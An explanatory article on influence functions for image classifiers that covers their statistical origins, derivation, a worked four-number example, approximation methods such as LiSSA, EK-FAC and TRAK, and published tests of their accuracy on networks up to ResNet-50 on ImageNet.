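# What influence functions can do for large vision models: explaining predictions, finding bad training data, detecting poisoning and estimating uncertainty

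## What does an influence function measure, and why apply it to image models?

An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points counted for slightly less or were removed. For an image classifier, the formula takes one training image and one test image and gives an influence score, which is the predicted change in the classifier's error on the test image if the training image had been missing. A positive score means the training image helped, since the error would rise without it, and a negative score means it did harm. Influence functions are one family of training data attribution methods, which trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that produced it.

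People want such a number because they can no longer check the data by hand. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review, describes training sets collected from the web and labeled by simple rules or non-expert crowd workers, with no budget for checking. Wrong labels and odd images get in. When a classifier makes a strange mistake, the natural way to test a suspect training image is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that image and measuring what changes. The test is fair but impractical at scale, because testing a million images would take a million training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that measuring even one example's effect may, in the worst case, require repeating all of training. An influence function uses calculus to estimate the effect without retraining.

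### Training, loss, gradient and Hessian

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as cat, frog and truck. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a single image. It is near zero when the correct label gets a probability near one, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training images as low as possible.

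Training uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. At a minimum, where no small change lowers the average loss, the average gradient is zero. Most individual images still have nonzero gradients, but these cancel out across the training set. If one of these images is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the minimum moves.

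How far the trained parameters shift when an image is removed from the training set depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around those parameters. Removing an image barely shifts them in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move there raises the loss a lot, but it can shift them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 650 trillion entries for a network with 25.5 million parameters, so computing influence scores for such a network requires approximating it.

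Five names recur in the experiments on image models:

- CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- A ResNet is a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) with shortcut connections that make very deep stacks of layers trainable. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and the 25.5 million parameters just mentioned.
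- A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch bears on the others. One that Hammoudeh and Lowd mention has 300 million parameters.
- CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a model trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text, so that it can sort images by labels a user types in.

### From robust statistics to neural networks

Statisticians had the idea almost fifty years before it reached neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which measures how fast an estimate, such as a mean or median, changes when a little data is added at a given value. The paper was about robustness, the search for estimates that a few extreme observations cannot shift far.

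Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memo that credits the term "influence curve" to Hampel's work of 1968, arrived at the same derivative by modifying the jackknife. The ordinary jackknife measures how uncertain an estimate is by leaving out each observation in turn, recomputing the estimate, and looking at the spread of the results. Jaeckel reduced each observation's weight slightly instead of removing it, and took the limit as the reduction shrank to zero. Weight can vary continuously, so the estimate can be differentiated with respect to it.

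Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, worked out exactly how deleting one point changes a least-squares fit. In one example, using American employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year that most affected the fit was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, though 1956 had the largest residual after scaling for its standard error. So how badly a point fits is not a reliable guide to how much it affects the fit. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, covered groups of cases as well as single ones.

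These were small problems. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, note that the 1980 paper had 24 data points and ten parameters. They made the calculation practical for much larger models and showed how the results could be used, with image classifiers among their examples.

### Deriving the removal formula

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z with parameters θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Training has found θ₀, the parameters that minimise R. Koh and Liang, drawing on Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

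R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Each example already carries a weight of 1/n. Setting ε = −1/n therefore cancels z's weight, which is the same as removing it.

At the new minimum the gradient of this sum is zero. Call the move from the old parameters to the new ones Δ, and expand the gradient to first order around θ₀:

∇R(θ₀) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ₀)] Δ ≈ 0.

Here ∇ stands for a gradient, ∇² for a matrix of second derivatives, and H is the Hessian of R. The first term is zero, because θ₀ was a minimum. Inside the bracket, ε ∇²L multiplies Δ, and since both ε and Δ are small their product is smaller still, so the derivation drops it. What remains is

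Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

With ε = −1/n, removing z moves the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

The last step is the chain rule. A small move Δ changes the loss on a test example by the test gradient times Δ, which gives

influence score = (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Hammoudeh and Lowd write the formula in this form. Koh and Liang's basic quantity describes adding weight, so it has a minus sign and no 1/n. This difference matters when comparing papers.

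Two parts of the formula capture effects that visual similarity would miss. An example with a high loss tends to have a large gradient, so badly fitted examples get more influence. The inverse Hessian measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. If those points hardly constrain the model's parameters in the direction that z pushes them, removing z has a larger effect. Koh and Liang tested the role of the inverse Hessian on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier that separates 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of the same digit as the test image was rated helpful and every image of the other digit harmful. The full formula correctly showed that many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. For example, an odd-looking 7 can lower the probability that the model gives to another 7.

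### A worked example with four numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with half the squared error, ½(θ − x)², as the loss. The best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss for a value x is θ − x, and the Hessian is 1.

If we now remove the 10, whose gradient at the fit is 4 − 10 = −6, the formula predicts a move of −6/4 = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the prediction is off by 0.5. This error comes from the term the derivation dropped. With that term included, the curvature after removal is 1 − ¼ = ¾ instead of 1, and the predicted move becomes −1.5/¾ = −2, which is exactly right. Cook's formula for regression includes the same correction as a factor of 1/(1 − v), where v, here ¼, measures how much weight a point has in determining its own fitted value.

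For a test value of 1, the loss before the removal is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the predicted change is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The loss actually falls to 0.5, a change of −4.0, so the estimate looks good. For a test value of 3, the gradient is 1 and the predicted change is −1.5, but the true change is 0. The fit moves from 4 to 2, which are equally far from 3, so the loss falls and then rises back to where it started. The formula is a linear approximation, so it doesn't capture this reversal.

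The same removal gives a good prediction for one test point and a useless one for another. Even the good prediction is partly luck, because two errors partly offset each other. The straight line overstates the fall in loss (it would give −6 for the true move of −2), while the formula understates the move.

| Value removed | Predicted fit | True fit | Test value 1: score | Test value 1: true change | Test value 3: score | Test value 3: true change |
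|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | 1.5 | 2.22 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | −4.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

For both test values, the scores rank the four removals correctly from most helpful to least, but the sizes of the scores are less reliable. Someone who used the size of the score to find the most influential value for the test value 3 would pick the 10, whose removal changes nothing.

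Using a training example as its own test point gives its self-influence, the estimated effect of the example on its own loss. The formula, which by convention omits the 1/n, is ∇L(z, θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀). Here it equals (4 − x)², so the four values have self-influences of 9, 4, 1 and 36. Dividing the last by four gives a predicted rise of 9 in the loss on the 10 when it is removed from the training data, while the actual rise is 14.

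Self-influence is high for examples that the rest of the data does not support, such as a 10 when the other values are 1, 2 and 3. Koh and Liang proposed using it to decide which training examples a person should check first, which requires no test set. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) later gave this practice some theoretical support. It proved that self-influence equals the Lipschitz constant of the attribution map, roughly the fastest rate at which attributions can change, under a suitable measure of distance. A high score still doesn't show whether an example is wrong. The 10 could be a mistyped 1.0 or a correct value, and a high-scoring photograph could be a dog labelled "cat" or the only picture of a rare breed.

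### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum, that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (it curves upwards in every direction), and that the change is small enough for a first-order approximation. The four-number example meets every condition except the last. With a million values, removing one would hardly move the mean, and the errors in the table would be nearly zero. Deep networks have plenty of data but break the other conditions. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe these conditions as "generally violated in deep networks", and *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation on language models, makes a similar point.

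The assumption of convergence is the first to fail, since engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Koh and Liang trained a digit classifier with only 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 steps still lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The formula also needs second derivatives, which do not exist at the kinks in many networks. Koh and Liang studied this problem on a simpler model with a kinked loss, where the raw formula badly overestimated the effect of removing training examples. Using a smoothed loss for the influence calculation raised the correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining to 0.95.

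The convexity assumption is a deeper problem, because the loss of a deep network has many valleys, and which one training ends up in depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that the same dataset can therefore yield different models, so "the model without this image" is not a single model. They propose predicting how the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs depends on the data. The valleys are also flat in some directions. In a perfectly flat direction the Hessian has no inverse, and the classical formula is undefined. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) starts from this objection. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted stably, but the formula then measures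 something slightly different.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that the linear estimate can fail when retraining would move the parameters far from their original values. If the loss has many minima, this may happen even when the change to the data is as small as one image in a million.

The broken assumptions probably don't invalidate the method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions without assuming convexity, as the limit of a procedure that differentiates through the steps of training. This gives the formula a second justification in deep learning, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula works well for any particular network, which has to be tested by experiment.

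### The four uses

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) wrote in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that success at ImageNet scale would open a range of applications, "including interpretability, robustness, data poisoning, and uncertainty estimation". In the same passage they doubted that removing one image out of 1.2 million could significantly alter a model at all, and their own estimates for a ResNet-50 turned out to be unreliable. Their list still describes well what people hope to get from influence functions on large image models.

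For interpretability, influence functions would let someone find the training images behind a puzzling prediction. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, removing the images with the most negative scores should help most. A person can look at those images and might see that many of them show wolves in snow.

A robust model keeps giving right answers when the pictures change through new backgrounds, poor light or deliberate tampering. An engineer could score the training images by their effect on the model's predictions for such pictures, then drop or down-weight the harmful ones, which probably include mislabelled images, and retrain.

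Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Koh and Liang derived a version of the influence formula that shows how to change a training image's pixels to most increase the loss on a chosen test image. An attacker can use it to alter the image, and the model's owner can compute the same quantity to measure how vulnerable the model is. After an attack, an investigator could rank the training images by their influence on the bad prediction.

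Uncertainty estimation goes back to Jaeckel's jackknife. Nobody should rely heavily on a prediction that would change a lot with slightly different training data. In the four-number example, the self-influences add up to 50, and dividing by n², or 16, gives Jaeckel's estimate of the variance of the mean, 3.125. The ordinary jackknife, which actually leaves out each value in turn, gives 4.17. The standard error of the fitted value, 4, is therefore about 1.8 by Jaeckel's method and 2.0 by the ordinary jackknife. With a standard error for every prediction, a hospital could send the uncertain ones to a radiologist.

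## How are influence scores computed for networks with millions of parameters?

Computing the inverse Hessian directly takes about np² + p³ operations for n training images and p parameters, with np² to build the matrix and p³ to invert it. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this comes to about 10²² operations, and storing the matrix at four bytes per entry would take 2.6 petabytes. The exact calculation is slow even for tiny models. *TLXML* (2025) timed influence calculations for networks that learn from many small tasks. Going from 63 to 1,379 parameters raised the time for the exact calculation from 152 to 2,682 seconds, while a version using the Gauss-Newton matrix stayed at about 86 seconds. That matrix is a common approximation of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the parameters and never has negative curvature.

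Koh and Liang save a lot of work by multiplying the test gradient by the inverse Hessian first. This gives a list of p numbers, here called s, that depends only on the test image. The score for any training image is then the dot product of s with that image's gradient, divided by n. This takes one hard calculation per test image instead of one per training image. It doesn't save work for self-influence, because each training image is its own test image and needs its own hard calculation.

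Even after computing s, finding the most influential images requires a gradient for every training image, which takes about as much compute as one epoch (one training pass through the dataset). *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) avoids this by scoring only training examples that resemble the query. The same approach would work for images, but it would miss influential ones that look nothing like the test image.

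### Conjugate gradients

Finding s means solving Hs = v, where v is the test gradient. A solver requires only a way to multiply H by a vector. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, and automatic differentiation can compute it with about as much computation as a gradient takes, without constructing H.

Conjugate gradients, the older of the two solvers that Koh and Liang describe, finds the s that minimises ½ s·Hs − v·s. The gradient of this expression, Hs − v, is zero at the minimum, so s solves Hs = v. Each iteration computes one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set, moves along a search direction until the expression stops decreasing, and picks a new direction that doesn't undo the earlier progress. An exact answer takes p iterations, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

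Conjugate gradients needs one trained model and the training data, and its only approximation is stopping early. But each iteration on ImageNet goes through 1.2 million images, and the curvature has to be positive in every direction. Estimating the Hessian-vector products from a sample of images would take less computation, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that conjugate gradients works poorly with the noise this adds. Researchers still use the method for small models and as a point of comparison.

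### Stochastic estimation

Stochastic estimation, often called LiSSA, uses the series 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, which works for any h between 0 and 2 and has an equivalent for matrices. After scaling the loss so that the series converges, one starts with r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + r − Hr. Each step uses a noisy estimate of Hr from one random training image or a small batch. The method needs extra memory only for a few lists of p numbers.

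Koh and Liang tested this on a linear digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. Ten repeats of 5,000 steps each gave accurate scores using fewer samples than there were training images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

The series converges slowly for deep networks because their loss is nearly flat in some directions. When the curvature h is 0.5, four terms give 1.875, close to the true value of 2, but when h is 0.01, a hundred terms give only about 63, far from the true value of 100. The method can therefore need thousands of steps. It is also hard to tune. In tests by Wang and colleagues on four datasets, the best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1, and the quality of the scores depended heavily on it.

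Choosing the samples more carefully helps somewhat. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, picked representative images instead of random ones. For VGG11, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut computing time by up to 30% and memory by about 40% for the same result. Stochastic estimation is still widely used, both alone and as part of newer methods.

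### Damping

Damping replaces H with H + λI, so the calculation divides the gradient's component in a direction of curvature h by h + λ instead of h. With λ = 0.01, this hardly changes the component in a direction of curvature 1. In a direction of curvature 0.0001, it reduces the factor multiplying the component from 10,000 to about 99.

If λ is too small, noise in the nearly flat directions can dominate the score. The stochastic recursion may also diverge, because the Hessian of a network that hasn't fully converged often has some negative curvature. If λ is too large, H + λI is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and the score becomes a dot product of two gradients that doesn't account for how the other images constrain the model. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for their small convolutional network.

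The effective damping can be much larger than the value the user sets. Wang and colleagues show that stopping the stochastic recursion after J steps of size α acts roughly like adding 1/(αJ) to λ. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this adds 0.1, which is ten times Koh and Liang's setting. Scaling has a similar effect. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* that when the code multiplies the Hessian by μ to make the series converge, the effective damping is λ/μ.

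Wang and colleagues disagree with Lyu and colleagues about whether to keep the flat directions. When Wang and colleagues removed them from the calculation for networks trained on digits and on clothing images, the scores became much worse at predicting the results of retraining. Lyu and colleagues argue that flat directions are best avoided because they turn small gradients into huge parameter changes. The disagreement probably comes from their different goals. Lyu and colleagues use the formula to edit a model's parameters, and too long a step can take the model outside the region where the approximation holds. Wang and colleagues only need the scores to rank the training images correctly. If so, light damping suits ranking training images, while editing a network calls for more caution.

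### EK-FAC

EK-FAC builds an approximate curvature matrix that is small enough to invert. Researchers first developed it to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues applied it to influence scores for language models in 2023. It uses the fact that, in an ordinary layer, the gradient for the weight linking an input to an output is the value of the input times the loss gradient at the output. The calculation goes as follows:

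1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix.
2. Run training images through the network and record two small matrices per layer, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients vary together.
3. Treat inputs and output gradients as independent, so that the layer's block is a product of these two matrices.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the two matrices. Combined in pairs, they give a set of directions for the whole block.
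5. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction and use that as its curvature. This correction is what separates EK-FAC from its predecessor, K-FAC.
6. To find s, rotate the test gradient into these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus λ, and rotate back.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block would have about 69 billion entries. The two small matrices have 524,288 entries in total. Wide networks still need a lot of extra storage. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* puts it at 5.25 times the size of the weights for layers that widen or narrow their input fourfold, as many layers in vision transformers do.

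EK-FAC needs to be fitted only once per model, and each new test image then takes little compute. This makes it attractive for self-influence, where a slow solver would have to start again for each of a million images.

More computation doesn't remove the error that steps 1 and 3 introduce into EK-FAC. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* argues that this error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but the proof assumes that EK-FAC has found the true eigenvectors, which assumes away much of the problem. Convolutional layers need further assumptions, such as that gradients at different positions in the image are uncorrelated. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* adds that EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers, so in language models it leaves out attention and normalisation. Vision transformers also contain both.

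Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it with stochastic steps. It uses the EK-FAC curvature to rescale each step so that the method progresses almost as fast along flat directions as along steep ones. It usually converged in under 200 steps, with the same step size on every dataset. The refined scores predicted the effects of retraining better in nearly all their tests, most clearly for a convolutional network.

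### TRAK

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the gradients smaller instead of simplifying the Hessian. A network's output is roughly a linear function of its parameters near their trained values, so the network behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are gradients. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it from millions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand, while roughly preserving dot products. The matrix to invert then has only a few thousand rows and columns. The score is the test image's compressed gradient times this inverse times the training image's compressed gradient, weighted by how far the model was from certainty about the training label. Averaging over several trained models reduces the noise. The result estimates the change in the model's log-odds for the correct label, which differs slightly from the change in loss.

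The compressed gradients take up most of the storage. Uncompressed ResNet-50 gradients for all of ImageNet would fill about 120 terabytes. Compressed to 4,096 numbers per image, they take 20 gigabytes for each model. Salzmann (2026) explains in *LoRIF* that longer compressed gradients give better scores but take more disk space and more time to read, and that the memory for the inverse grows with the square of their length. His method stores the gradients more compactly and cuts storage and query time by up to a factor of 20 compared with a similar projection method. He tested it on language models with up to 3.8 million training examples, about three times as many as in ImageNet.

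The compression can be slow if the code is naive. *ATHENA* (2026), which scores demonstrations used to train robots, measured 446 GPU-hours for a plain TRAK-style calculation on 30,200 time steps of data. A faster projection and inversion cut this to 1.1 hours.

### Doing without the Hessian

TracIn, from 2020, follows the training process instead of asking what happens at the minimum. A training step on image z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η times z's gradient, so it lowers the loss on the test image by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

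TracIn score = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z_test, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

As with the influence score, a positive value means the training image helped. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, TracIn assumes neither convexity nor convergence, but it also doesn't estimate the effect of leaving an image out. It measures how much the training steps on an image helped when they were taken, even if later training on similar images would have made up for its absence. Its running time and storage grow with the number of checkpoints, and each ResNet-50 checkpoint takes about 100 megabytes.

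In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) simplify this further by using only the final model. Their score is the dot product of the training image's gradient and the summed gradient of a validation set (images held back from training). This is equivalent to replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. They argue that early checkpoints can differ so much from the final model that including them makes the score less accurate. To make the score more stable, they average it over copies of the model with some units randomly switched off, which requires no retraining.

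They argue for dropping the Hessian because a badly estimated inverse is worse than none. On a small artificial dataset with a nonlinear network, their dot product separated mislabelled points from correct ones, and the usual influence scores did not. The cause may be an inaccurate solver more than the use of the Hessian. Wang and colleagues note that LiSSA-based scores have sometimes done worse than plain dot products in published comparisons, and their own scores improved when they solved for the inverse more accurately. Koh and Liang's experiment with 1s and 7s also showed that leaving out the inverse makes the scores less accurate.

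| Method | What stands in for the inverse Hessian | What must be kept | Use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | An iterative solution using all the data | One model | Small models, comparisons |
| Stochastic estimation | A truncated series using sampled data | One model | Common, and part of ASTRA |
| EK-FAC | Layer-by-layer factors | One model and its factors | A standard choice for large networks |
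| TRAK | The inverse of a small projected matrix | Several models and compressed gradients | Common, with newer variants |
| TracIn | Nothing; sums over training | Several checkpoints | Mostly a cheap baseline |
| Inner product | The identity matrix | One model | A cheap option for filtering data |

Every method in the table gives one number per training image for each test image or validation set, but the numbers are in different units, so only the rankings can be compared across methods.

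### Measured costs

Lyu and colleagues timed several solvers on models with 5,000 to 20 million parameters. They also measured each answer's error in satisfying Hs = v, where 0 is exact and an answer of all zeros scores 1. For the largest model, LiSSA took 5.1 seconds but had an error of 0.78. Conjugate gradients reached 0.46 and used 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Their own solver reached 0.05 in 5.9 seconds with 864 megabytes, but it solved for only a tenth of the parameters, and its error was defined accordingly, so the comparison favors it. Damping also raises LiSSA's error, because a damped answer isn't meant to satisfy the undamped equation. The times cover only the solver, not the pass through the training set.

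*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compared EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 with a sampling method that randomly perturbs the trained parameters and records how the losses on two images rise and fall together. EK-FAC was about five times faster for a ResNet-9 with two million parameters. For the largest language models in the same paper, the sampling method was about a hundred times faster because it has no slow fitting stage. *Traceprop* (2026) ran TRAK with five checkpoints of a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. This took 691 seconds on a GPU, and the scores had almost no correlation with the results of retraining.

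Timings for larger vision models are harder to find. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* scored training images for a ResNet-50 on photographs of flowers and for a vision transformer on photographs of food, but gives no running times. As a rough estimate, scoring all of ImageNet for one test image takes about one epoch of gradient computation. A ResNet-50 typically trains for around 90 epochs, so this is on the order of 1% of the compute of a training run.

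Computing influence scores for CLIP would take much more computing resources. Even with each gradient compressed to 4,096 numbers, the gradients for its 400 million captioned images would fill 6.6 terabytes. The formula would also need to change, because CLIP learns by comparing each image with the other captions in its batch, so an image-caption pair has no loss of its own.

### Scoring only the last layer

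Many applications avoid most of this computation by treating everything below the last layer as fixed. Koh and Liang did this when they used Inception v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, to tell dogs from fish with 1,800 training images. Only the top layer learned from these images, so the model was a logistic regression on 2,048 features. Its Hessian has about four million entries, and a laptop can invert it in seconds. The loss is also convex in these weights, so the formula's assumptions nearly hold. A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes has about two million weights in its last layer, so even this small part of the network needs one of the approximations above.

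In the last layer, an image's gradient is its features multiplied by the errors in its predicted probabilities. A score computed from this layer alone therefore measures a training image's effect on a test image only through features that the network already computes. If the earlier layers learned to detect snow from photographs of wolves in snow, removing those photographs would change the features, and a last-layer score would not measure that change.

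Freezing parameters can also make the estimated model change less reliable. Lyu and colleagues used influence functions to remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then measured accuracy on the other nine. Retraining without the class gave 85.9%, and updating every parameter with the classical formula gave 84.5%. Freezing all but a selected set of parameters gave 80.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. Their method also changes only a tenth of the parameters, but it applies the change that best cancels the whole network's gradient, and matched retraining at 85.9%.

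If the features come from a pretrained model and stay fixed, a last-layer score leaves out nothing about the new training images, but it can't trace a prediction back to the images used in pretraining. For example, if a hospital trains a small classifier on CLIP's features, the scores can point to a mislabelled scan in the hospital's own collection, but not to any image CLIP was trained on.

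## How accurate are influence estimates for vision models?

An influence score can be accurate by one measure and useless by another. In the four-number example, the scores for the test value 3 ranked the removals correctly, but the 10 had the largest score even though removing it changed nothing. The uses in later sections depend on different kinds of accuracy.

| Kind of accuracy | What it means | A use that depends on it |
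|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | The images with the largest scores really have the largest effects | Tracing a bad prediction to its causes |
| Whole ranking | The order is right for ordinary images too | Discarding the least useful half of a dataset |
| Sign | Helpful images score above zero and harmful ones below | Deciding whether to keep an image |
| Group sum | Added-up scores match the effect of removing the images together | Predicting how a model would do without one source of photographs |
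| Size | The score equals the change in loss | Putting an error bar on a prediction |
| Stability | Another training run on the same data gives similar scores | Blaming the data for a mistake and not one run's bad luck |

### Leave-one-out correlation and the linear datamodeling score

Leave-one-out correlation measures how well influence scores match the results of retraining. A researcher picks a test image and some training images, retrains the model without each training image in turn, and correlates the changes in test loss with the scores. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 when there is no relation.

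The choice of training images determines what a retraining test measures. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, most researchers test only the 40 to 100 images with the largest scores. This checks the order near the top of the ranking but misses any important image that scored low. A random sample would test the whole ranking, but most images in it would have effects too small to measure.

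The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, comes from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. It tests groups of images:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, for example 100 subsets that each contain half the images.
2. Train models on each subset and record their output for a test image. Park and colleagues trained five per subset and averaged them.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the images in it.
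4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many test images.

LDS measures how well summed influence scores rank random groups of training examples. The effects of random groups are easier to predict than those of some groups that matter in practice. For example, removing one of two near-duplicate photographs may change little while removing both changes a lot, and summing their scores does not capture this. *Under the Influence* lists missed group effects among the known weaknesses of influence functions.

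LDS is also related to the individual scores. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the effects of images add up, the Pearson correlation across random subsets equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects. A method can therefore have a low LDS even if it ranks the most influential images correctly. Suppose 10 of 50,000 training images each change the test loss by 1 unit and the rest have no effect. A method scores the ten correctly but adds random errors of about 0.05 to all the others. The ten still score far above the rest, but the correlation is only about 0.27 because the errors on the other images add up.

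Neither test checks whether the scores have the right sign or size. Adding the same constant to every score can make harmful images look helpful, and doubling every score makes the sizes wrong, but neither change affects either correlation.

### From a small digit classifier to a ResNet-50

Koh and Liang's results first made influence functions look promising for neural networks. They trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST and picked a test digit that it misclassified. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they removed that image alone and trained the network for another 30,000 steps. The actual changes in loss on the test digit had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the changes predicted by influence functions. For a linear digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential images.

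Basu and colleagues tested how far this extends. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Beyond about five layers, the predicted parameter changes matched the actual ones poorly, and the curvature of the loss rose with depth. Stochastic estimation did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so the solver was not the main cause.

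They then repeated Koh and Liang's digit experiment. With weight decay, the scores of the most influential training images again agreed with retraining, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Agreement was much weaker for training images at the 30th percentile of influence. Good agreement for the top images is therefore little evidence that the whole ranking is accurate.

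For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the 40 most influential training images for each of two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
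| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 removals. With so few removals, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.16 in either direction. The overall fall is far too large to be chance, but most of the ResNet-50 results are hard to distinguish from zero.

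Weight decay did not always help. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss image was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it. Basu and colleagues used the same decay setting for every network and suspect that each network needs its own. In a separate test on a deeper network, raising the setting from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

The results were worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Over several test images, a ResNet-18 had a Spearman correlation of 0.11, while the small digit network had 0.78 in a similar test. Correlations for group sums were also low, ranging across group sizes from 0.01 to 0.21 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

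### The ImageNet test

Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on all 1.2 million ImageNet images and chose two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. For each, they took the 50 training images with the highest influence scores, removed each of these in turn and trained for two more epochs. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the scores and the retraining results were below 0.15 for both test images. With 50 removals, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.14, so the scores may have had no relation to the retraining results.

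But the retraining results were doubtful. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The fall must have been for the kit fox, whose loss had been 2.634, since the gila monster's was only 0.081. Even if removing one image out of 1.2 million changed the loss by 0.01, which would be a lot, the 0.679 fall from extra training would be almost 70 times as large.

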